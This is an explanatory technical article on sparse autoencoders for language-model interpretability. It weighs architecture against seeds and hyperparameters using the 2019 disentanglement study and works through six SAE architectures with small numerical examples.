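# Does sparse autoencoder architecture matter more than random seeds and hyperparameters?

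## What a sparse autoencoder is and what the 2019 study found

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rewrites a vector of numbers from inside the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a series of SAE architectures, usually with evidence that the new design improves on the old ones.

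It is not obvious whether those improvements come from the designs. Training an SAE involves many other choices, such as how sparse to make it and how large its dictionary should be. Training also starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different SAEs. In 2019, researchers in a neighbouring field, from ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Google, trained more than 12,000 image models with six competing methods. They concluded that random seeds and tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method. If the same holds for SAEs, many published comparisons of architectures mostly reflect luck and tuning effort.

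### Activations, latents and the dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a vector of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. Most of these numbers don't track a single property of the text, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a space with *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another, so some features' directions must overlap when there are more features than dimensions. The overlap does limited damage if few features are active at the same time.

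An SAE tries to recover those overlapping directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, and $f$ is a list of numbers, one for each latent (hidden unit) of the SAE. Each latent has an encoder vector, which is a row of $W_{enc}$. To compute the latent's number in $f$, the SAE takes the dot product of that row and the activation, adds a bias and applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$, which in the simplest case (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero. The latent fires if the result is above zero. Each latent also has a decoder vector, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. The SAE multiplies this vector by the latent's number in $f$ and adds it to the reconstruction.

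A latent is a unit in the SAE, and a feature is the property or direction that researchers take the latent to represent, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Keeping them apart helps because researchers can be wrong about what a latent represents, and the language model may not use that property at all.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

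The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error. The term $S(f)$ penalizes activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs instead cap the number of active latents. Without a penalty or a cap, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy every activation perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for positive values and one for negative values, which would reveal nothing about the model.

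Researchers often report the error as explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The matching number for sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token. In one public SAE with about 16,000 latents, L0 is 59, so a typical token activates fewer than one latent in 250. Letting more latents fire generally lowers the reconstruction error, which is why a comparison of two architectures at different L0 tells a reader very little about the architectures.

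The number of latents in an SAE is its dictionary size, or width. The person training the SAE chooses the width without knowing how many features the model has. Widths vary greatly. Shi and colleagues list dictionaries of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of those 34 million ever fire.

For SAEs, "architecture" means only the rule that makes the latents sparse and the training loss that goes with it. The six main architectures are ReLU-L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. All six use some form of the encoder and decoder described above.

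That leaves the training seed, the number that fixes an SAE's random initial weights and sometimes the order of the training data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes the standard way to test the seed's effect, which is to train several SAEs on the same data with identical settings except for the seed, then compare them in pairs. Unlike with the other ingredients, there is no reason before training to prefer one seed to another. For someone choosing an architecture, the variation between seeds is therefore noise, and a difference between architectures has to be large enough to distinguish from that noise.

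### Splitting and absorption

Width and sparsity affect which latents an SAE ends up with, as well as how well it reconstructs. Two effects come up constantly.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that respond to the first letter of a word, a property anyone can check. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one of these SAEs, one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both latents identifies L-words much more accurately than a classifier that uses only one, and they use such jumps in accuracy to detect splits. They don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem. Both latents are easy to find,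 and for some purposes the two are more useful than a single "starts with L" latent.

Feature absorption is a worse problem, in which a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific latent covers them. Another Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, and it does so fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on the token "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the language model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The "short" latent had therefore been carrying the first-letter information for that word. Someone who looked only at the words on which the general latent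 fires would see a clean list of S-words and conclude that it tracked the letter.

Absorption follows from the arithmetic of sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each present with strength 1 or not at all, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". An SAE whose two latents match these features has to fire both on the word "short", for a total activity of 2. Now change the "short" latent so that its decoder vector contains both directions, and keep the general latent off whenever "short" appears. The reconstruction is exactly as good and the activity is 1. (Many SAEs force decoder vectors to have length one. The merged latent then has to fire at about 1.41, still less than 2.)

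Chanin and colleagues trained a toy SAE on data of this kind, which they generated from four known directions, the true features. The general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. Applying Shi and colleagues' formula for the L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' activity) to those rates shows that absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 without increasing error. The toy SAE did show absorption, but the same setup recovered all four features perfectly when they fired independently of each other.

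The formula covers only one family of solutions and does not prove that the best possible SAE always absorbs. But it shows that ranking SAEs by explained variance and L0 can be misleading, because absorption improves L0 without changing explained variance.

### Six methods, seven data sets, fifty seeds

The worry about seeds comes from research on disentangled representations. This research aims to train a network on unlabelled images so that each number in its internal code stands for one factor behind the images, such as an object's shape, position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) begin *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by proving that this is impossible in general.

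For example, two independent factors might each follow a standard bell curve. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two numbers that each mix both factors but are still independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that first undoes the rotation will produce the same images from them, so the images give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. Locatello and colleagues show that any set of independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many such mixed alternatives. A method can still succeed on real data, but only through an inductive bias, an assumption that happens to suit the data. Where several answers fit the data equally well, the random starting point may well determine which one the method finds.

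Their experiment compared six variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. An ordinary VAE maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The left-hand term rewards good reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes codes that stray from a fixed distribution with independent coordinates. Each of the six variants adds pressure towards independence in its own way:

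- β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a factor β.
- AnnealedVAE controls how much information the code may carry and raises the limit during training.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code, and differ in how they estimate it.
- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the code towards the identity.

The training objective in the 2019 study corresponds to the SAE architecture, and the strength of the added pressure corresponds roughly to the sparsity setting. All the models in the study used the same network layers.

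Locatello and colleagues gave each objective six regularization strengths and trained every combination with 50 seeds on each of seven data sets. This produced 1,800 models per data set and 12,600 in all, and took the equivalent of about two and a half years on a single graphics processor. They kept the optimizer, the batch size and the length of the code (ten numbers) fixed. They scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. The Mutual Information Gap, for example, measures how much more information the best coordinate of the code contains about each true factor than the second-best does. A large gap means that the code represents the factor mostly in one coordinate.

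The scores of the six objectives overlapped heavily. No objective was consistently ahead, and in many cases a lucky run with a bad regularization strength beat an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues also tried to predict the scores from the settings. The objective alone explained 37% of the variance on average, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. They attribute the rest to the seed.

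### How to compute a variance share

A variance share is the fraction of the spread in scores that one factor accounts for. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take two SAE architectures, A and B, at two sparsity settings, with two seeds each:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.74 |
| Architecture B | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.80 |

The average of all eight scores is 0.70. The squared differences between the scores and this average add up to 0.0304, which is the spread to explain.

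To calculate the architecture's share, we replace each score with the average for its architecture, which is 0.67 for A and 0.73 for B. Each of the eight values is then 0.03 from the overall average, so the sum of squares is 8 × 0.03² = 0.0072, or 24% of the total of 0.0304. For the sparsity setting, the averages are 0.65 and 0.75, so the sum is 8 × 0.05² = 0.0200, or 66%. The seed accounts for the remaining differences between each score and the average of its cell in the table. These are all 0.02, so the sum is 8 × 0.02² = 0.0032, or about 10%. The least-squares regression on categories that Locatello and colleagues ran does the same calculation, because its best prediction for each category is the category's average.

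Architecture's small share in these figures depends on which settings the experimenter ran. If only setting 2 had been run, the four remaining scores would average 0.75 and their total spread would be 0.0052, of which architecture would account for 0.0036, or 69%. If both settings were run but setting 2 added 0.20 to every score instead of 0.10, architecture's share would fall to 8%.

These three cases differ only in the range of settings. In each, B beats A by 0.06 at every setting, and two seeds of the same recipe differ by 0.04. A variance share depends on which models somebody chose to train, and a wide enough sweep of any one setting will make everything else look unimportant. Conversely, including a single very bad method will inflate the share that goes to "method". An effect size in points of score is harder to manipulate in this way, which is a reason to ask for one whenever a paper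 reports shares.

### Do the figures bear out the summary?

Locatello and colleagues summarize their analysis: "The objective function appears to have less impact." *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) attributes "only 37%" of the variance to the objective, so hyperparameters and seeds seem to matter more.

If the objective explains 37% and the objective with the regularization strength explains 59%, then the strength adds about 22% and the seed accounts for the remaining 41%. Together, the seed and the strength outweigh the objective, 63% to 37%, but separately the seed is only slightly ahead of the objective and the strength is well behind it. The 22% also overstates the strength's own effect, because it includes every case in which the best strength depends on the objective. So seeds and tuning together matter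 more than the method on average, but tuning alone does not for the one setting tuned in the study.

It also matters what the averages cover. They come from 42 separate regressions, one for each combination of data set and disentanglement measure. Reconstruction quality isn't among the scores, nor is performance on any later task. And the 42 results are all over the place. The objective's share runs from 1%, for the BetaVAE score on a data set of cars, to 89%, for the same score on Scream-dSprites, which shows simple shapes against patches of Munch's painting. Averaging the published shares over the six measures gives this picture (rounding makes some rows add up to 101):

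| Data set | Objective | Regularization strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| All 42 results | 37% | 22% | 41% |

The objective explains the most on SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, while the seed explains the most on Noisy-dSprites and Cars3D. Across the 42 results, the objective explains more than the strength in 29 and more than the seed in 18. The average of 37% combines these two kinds of data set and doesn't describe a typical one well. Some of the high shares may also come from a single failing method, which can make the choice of method look decisive. Locatello and colleagues mention that AnnealedVAE performs poorly on Scream-dSprites.

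Their practical advice holds up better against this than their summary sentence does. A large share doesn't help a practitioner choose a method for new data if the best method changes from one data set to the next. To test how well good settings carry over, they picked the best objective and strength for one seed, measure and data set, and checked how often that choice did at least as well as a randomly selected model. On the same data set and measure, with a new seed, it did so 80.7% of the time. On a different data set the figure was 59.3%, and with a different measure as well it was 54.9%, hardly better than a coin toss. The settings clearly mattered, but no ranking of them held in general, and without labels there was no way to find the ranking for a particular data set and measure.

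Locatello and colleagues tested six preset values of one setting per objective, and they say that other values might have favoured particular methods. For β-VAE, the values ran from β = 1, which is an ordinary VAE, to 16. If they had trained each objective at only one recommended strength, the setting's 22% share would have disappeared, and the objective's share would have risen to about 47% if the other gaps had stayed the same. They did not vary the length of the code, the optimizer or the batch size. All seven data sets were images, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors.

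The measures of disentanglement are another weak point, because how much the method matters depends on which measure one trusts. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) is an extended version of the 2019 study, with more than 14,000 models and the same 37% and 59%. It shows two models that look about equally well disentangled. The Mutual Information Gap gives them 0.66 and 0.33, while DCI Disentanglement reverses the order, with 0.77 and 0.94.

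The six objectives in the 2019 study were all VAEs with an extra penalty. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares a more varied set of methods and reports their spread over seeds. On MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm, FactorVAE gets 0.152 ± 0.025 on the FactorVAE score, while a newer method called DisDiff-VQ gets 0.617 ± 0.070, a gap too large for seeds to explain. On Cars3D the same two methods get 0.906 ± 0.052 and 0.976 ± 0.018, a gap that a lucky seed might well close. Fifty seeds were enough for the 2019 study to show that its six objectives were hard to tell apart on many of its data sets, but this didn't establish that methods don't matter in general.

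The seed's influence can also depend on the method. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), β-VAE's DCI score on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, while the scores for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE varied little. Attributing all the leftover variance to the seed hides this difference between methods. A method that gave consistent results across seeds would be valuable even if its average score were ordinary.

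### From image codes to language models

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in SAEs in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained small language models on three artificial languages (matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English grammar), then trained SAEs on those models' activations. They scored each SAE by the percentage of the model's outputs that were still valid when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. They varied the sparsity rule (an L1 penalty or TopK) and how they normalized the SAE's inputs and outputs.

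Normalization had drastic effects. On the English fragment, TopK SAEs averaged 92% without normalization and under 1% when Menon and colleagues normalized both the inputs and the reconstructions. They saw no clear trend across languages, sparsity rules and normalization schemes, and said this was consistent with the 2019 findings.

The sensitivity is real, but the study's own figures don't support the stronger reading that the sparsity rule matters less. TopK beat L1 in 11 of the 12 matched comparisons, often by a huge margin, such as 92% against 0.3% on the English fragment without normalization. The variance-share calculation, applied to the 24 published averages, attributes about 41% to the sparsity rule and about 24% to normalization. Those shares have all the weaknesses of the method. The averages smooth over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, they contain no information about seeds,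 and the L1 penalty fails nearly everywhere, which inflates the sparsity rule's share. The models were also tiny. Still, architecture had a large effect in the one early study that explicitly links SAEs to the 2019 result.

Disentanglement researchers worked with images whose true factors they knew, so their scores measured, however imperfectly, whether the code had found those factors. For an SAE trained on a real language model, nobody knows the true features. The usual scores instead measure how well the reconstruction works or how useful the latents are for some task, and two SAEs can score the same while having different latents.

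*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows that two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well even when few of their features match. The study trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations and compared the smaller runs with the largest. For a BatchTopK SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction at 50 million tokens was very close to that of the full run, but only 29% of features had a strict one-to-one match. At 5 million tokens, only 2% did. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed, but seeds have a similar effect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that fail to reappear under a new seed have little individual effect on what the SAE does.

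Whether architecture matters more than seeds and hyperparameters is therefore two questions. The first is whether architecture changes benchmark scores. Answering it requires training several architectures side by side and comparing the score gaps between them with the gaps that come from seeds, hyperparameters and benchmark noise. The second is whether architecture changes the features an SAE learns. Answering it requires matching the latents of one SAE to those of another and checking whether two architectures differ more than two seeds of the same architecture do. Neither a large effect on scores nor a tie on every benchmark would settle whether the SAEs had learned the same features.

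## How the six architectures work

All six architectures start from the same numbers. For each token, the encoder gives latent $i$ a pre-activation

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's row of $W_{enc}$ and $b_i$ is its bias. The architectures differ in how they turn these pre-activations into the list $f$ and in the loss that trains the weights. The oldest dates from 2023. The other five followed between April 2024 and March 2025, each as a repair to something in its predecessors.

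A small example helps to compare them. Suppose an SAE with four latents processes two tokens and computes these pre-activations:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose also that the four decoder vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other (an orthonormal decoder), and that using all of these numbers would reconstruct both activations perfectly. Each latent with a wrong value then adds the square of its error to the reconstruction error. In a real dictionary the decoder vectors overlap, so the errors don't add up this simply. Every design in the example has an L0 of 2.

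### ReLU-L1 and shrinkage

The oldest design keeps every positive pre-activation and penalizes the total activity:

$$f_i = \max(0, z_i), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The sum is the L1 norm of $f$, hence the name. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and they wanted units that were easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) developed the same approach independently.

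Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, studied one with 4,096 latents in detail, and argued that its typical latent was interpretable. They chose a fairly weak method because a stronger one might extract features that the language model cannot access. Some latents stopped firing during training, so they periodically reset these "dead latents" to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. They also looked for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory.

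The ideal penalty would be L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient (the slope that training follows). The L1 penalty has one, but it increases with the size of each activation, not just with the number of active latents. Halving every number in $f$ and doubling every decoder vector would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fix the length of the decoder vectors at one.

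Charging for size makes activations too small. Take a latent whose correct value is $a$. With an orthonormal decoder, the part of the loss that depends on this latent is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The best value is therefore always $\lambda/2$ below the correct one, and a latent whose correct value is less than $\lambda/2$ doesn't fire at all. This is shrinkage.

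In the example, $\lambda = 1.4$ gives a shrinkage of 0.7, which the encoder can produce by lowering every bias by 0.7. Token 1 is left with activations of 2.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and token 2 with a single activation of 0.1. That makes four active latents over two tokens, as the budget allows. The squared error is 2.26, of which 1.96 comes from shrinking these four latents and only 0.30 from the latents that no longer fire.

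*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* measured the effect in Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. Giving each latent a scale factor and retraining the decoder without the penalty cut the reconstruction error by 9%. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions had raised the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the retraining method removed 24% of that increase.

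The derivation implies that a feature's frequency should not affect its shrinkage. But the rescaling a latent needed correlated with its frequency (0.79) about as strongly as with its strength (−0.71), so the constant subtraction is only part of what happens in a real SAE. The post suggests that rare features also suffer from noise in the encoder, which retraining the decoder can't fix.

### Gated

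The bias in a ReLU encoder controls both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Lowering it screens out weak, accidental activity, but it also weakens every genuine activation by the same amount. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two decisions:

$$g_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i^{gate}, \qquad f_i = \mathbb{1}[g_i > 0]\cdot\max(0,\; \rho_i\, w_i \cdot x + b_i^{mag})$$

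The gate $g_i$ decides whether the latent fires, and the other factor sets its strength. Both use the same direction $w_i$, which keeps the number of extra parameters small. The strength has its own bias and its own positive scale $\rho_i$. The loss has three terms:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(0,g_i) + \|x-\hat{x}_{frozen}(\max(0,g))\|_2^2$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the strengths. But the gate's on-off step blocks the gradient from the reconstruction error, and with the penalty alone, training would close the gates. The last term prevents this by training the gate values to reconstruct the activation too. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so this extra training can't alter the real one.

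In the example, a gate that opens above 0.7 lets through 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9 for token 1 and 0.8 for token 2, all at full strength. These are the same four latents that ReLU-L1 kept, but the error falls from 2.26 to 0.30.

On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU-L1 SAEs for comparable fidelity. Training a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation per step, so they gave the ReLU-L1 SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. The Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage. Human raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from judged 342 latents and scored the Gated ones 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2. The confidence interval of 0 to 0.26 was too wide to establish a difference.

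Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated SAEs improve on ReLU-L1 SAEs more by learning better directions than by removing shrinkage. They took trained ReLU-L1 SAEs, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and relearned only the strengths. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to Gated SAEs remained.

Their published runs on Gemma-7B point to dead latents as another possible cause. One ReLU-L1 SAE at layer 6, with an L0 of 18.1, had almost no shrinkage, yet only 17% of its latents were alive. It recovered 95.3% of the language model's loss, on a scale where 100% means the reconstruction does no harm and 0% means it is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros. A Gated SAE at the same layer, with an L0 of 14.3, recovered 99.4%, with 99% of its latents alive. Some of that difference may reflect how well each training run went. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few patterns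 as to which runs ended up with many dead latents.

### TopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty altogether. Their design, which adapts an idea from 2013, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

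Nothing pushes activations to shrink, because their size isn't penalized. L0 is $k$, so nobody has to search for the $\lambda$ that produces the desired sparsity, which makes comparisons much easier.

The auxiliary term $L_{aux}$ addresses dead latents by training a group of them, usually 512, to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. Its weight $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. Gao and colleagues also initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder. They saw up to 90% of latents die without such measures, but with them only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

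With $k=2$, TopK keeps 3.0 and 1.2 for token 1, and 0.8 and 0.5 for token 2. The error is 0.86, nearly all of it from dropping the 0.9 on token 1.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active on each token and then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths went up on average for ReLU SAEs, as they should if the penalty had held them down, but showed no such trend for TopK SAEs. Using these new strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with the experiment on Gated SAEs.

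Gao and colleagues reported that on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU-L1 SAEs at the same L0, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. They also reported that TopK and Gated SAEs performed about equally well. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-latent TopK SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

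Gao and colleagues also noted that using exactly $k$ latents on every token is probably not ideal, and that constraining the average number per token would be better. TopK SAEs also overfit to their value of $k$. When the researchers let many more than $k$ latents fire after training, the reconstruction got worse. Training on two values of $k$ at once fixed this, but made the reconstruction slightly less accurate at the original $k$.

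### JumpReLU

A month after TopK, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed a design in which the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

Here $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active latents, so the loss adds the same penalty for a weak activation as for a strong one. The design also needs neither the side task in the Gated loss nor the sorting in TopK.

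With a threshold of 0.7, JumpReLU keeps 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 in the example, which leaves an error of 0.30. Each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss. Dropping a latent of strength $z$ removes that penalty but adds $z^2$ to the error, so it lowers the loss whenever $z$ is below $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A $\lambda$ of 0.49 therefore gives a threshold of 0.7. An L1 penalty with the same cutoff would also subtract 0.7 from every value it kept.

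The thresholds are hard to learn. Moving a threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 changes nothing on a token whose pre-activation is 0.9 or 0.2. For any given token, the loss changes only when the threshold crosses the pre-activation, and then it jumps. The gradient with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training would never move it.

Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold always switches the latent off on a few of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this average:

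$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the pre-activation lies right at the threshold. In the brackets, $I_i$ is the rise in reconstruction error from switching the latent off there, and $\lambda$ is the resulting drop in the sparsity penalty. If $I_i$ is larger than $\lambda$, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold.

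A finite batch has almost no tokens exactly at the threshold, so training estimates the slope from tokens within a small window around it. It does this by replacing the derivative of the jump with an invented one that is nonzero inside the window, a method called a straight-through estimator. A window that is too narrow contains too few tokens and makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too wide biases the estimate by including tokens that aren't really at the threshold. The chosen width is 0.001 for normalized activations.

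The first tests of JumpReLU used dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B, at three places in each of three layers. At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated and as well as TopK or slightly better. Human raters found latents from all three about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU "a mild improvement". However, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary.

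Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) then used JumpReLU for the Gemma Scope collection. Few others trained their own JumpReLU SAEs, according to the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. It attributes BatchTopK's popularity to how much easier it is to train. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) included a revised training method for JumpReLU, which the post recommends to people who had given up on the original. Two studies of JumpReLU may therefore have used quite different training methods, and a poor score for one method doesn't necessarily count against the other.

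### BatchTopK

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) kept TopK's loss but let the number of active latents vary between tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK pools all the pre-activations and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. In the example, the four largest of the eight are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, so token 1 gets three latents and token 2 gets one. Where TopK kept the 0.5 on token 2, BatchTopK keeps the 0.9 on token 1, which reduces the error from 0.86 to 0.30.

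Pooling makes the latents that fire on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. If token 2 shared its batch with a token whose pre-activations were 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, its 0.5 would survive. This dependence is a problem for someone using the SAE to study a sentence, so Bussmann and colleagues use the pooled selection only in training. Afterwards they average the smallest surviving activation per batch over a number of batches and use the result as a fixed threshold for every latent and token.

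A trained BatchTopK SAE is thus run as a JumpReLU SAE with a single global threshold. The practice continues in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses it for every SAE it trains. The switch can change which latents are active on an individual token, as the 0.5 above shows, but the threshold is set to keep the average number active about the same.

In the first tests, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens that used very few latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B its lower reconstruction error led to better predictions by the language model only at $k=16$, the sparsest of three settings. The comparison with JumpReLU was slightly uneven because Bussmann and colleagues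 could match the L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs only approximately, by adjusting $\lambda$.

### Matryoshka

None of these repairs addresses absorption. Absorption lets an SAE use one fewer active latent, so an L0 penalty or a fixed $k$ encourages it just as an L1 penalty does. Chanin and colleagues found it in Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that it can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

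Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction part of the loss instead. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of nested prefixes. In their main experiment these were the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

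$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m} \|x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses whichever of them it contains. A latent near the start counts in every term of the sum, so it has to be useful on its own, which favours general features. Later latents count in fewer terms and can specialize.

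The "short" example shows why this should discourage absorption. The word has two directions, each of strength 1. Suppose the first prefix contains the general latent but not the specific one. If the general latent fires on "short", the first prefix recovers one direction and has an error of 1. If the specific latent has absorbed the general direction, the general latent stays off, so the first prefix recovers neither direction and has an error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases. Absorption still frees one active latent for use elsewhere, but it now adds 1 to the loss for every prefix that contains the general latent but not the specific one.

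Absorption carries no extra penalty if both latents sit between the same two cutoffs, because every prefix then contains both or neither. Bussmann and colleagues tried drawing new cutoffs at random for each batch, which would separate more pairs, but the fixed cutoffs scored slightly better on Gemma 2 2B.

The first test of the Matryoshka SAE used artificial data with known features arranged in a tree, so that a specific feature never appeared without its parent. This test used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of BatchTopK. The ordinary SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its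 own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that also fired on "Lily".

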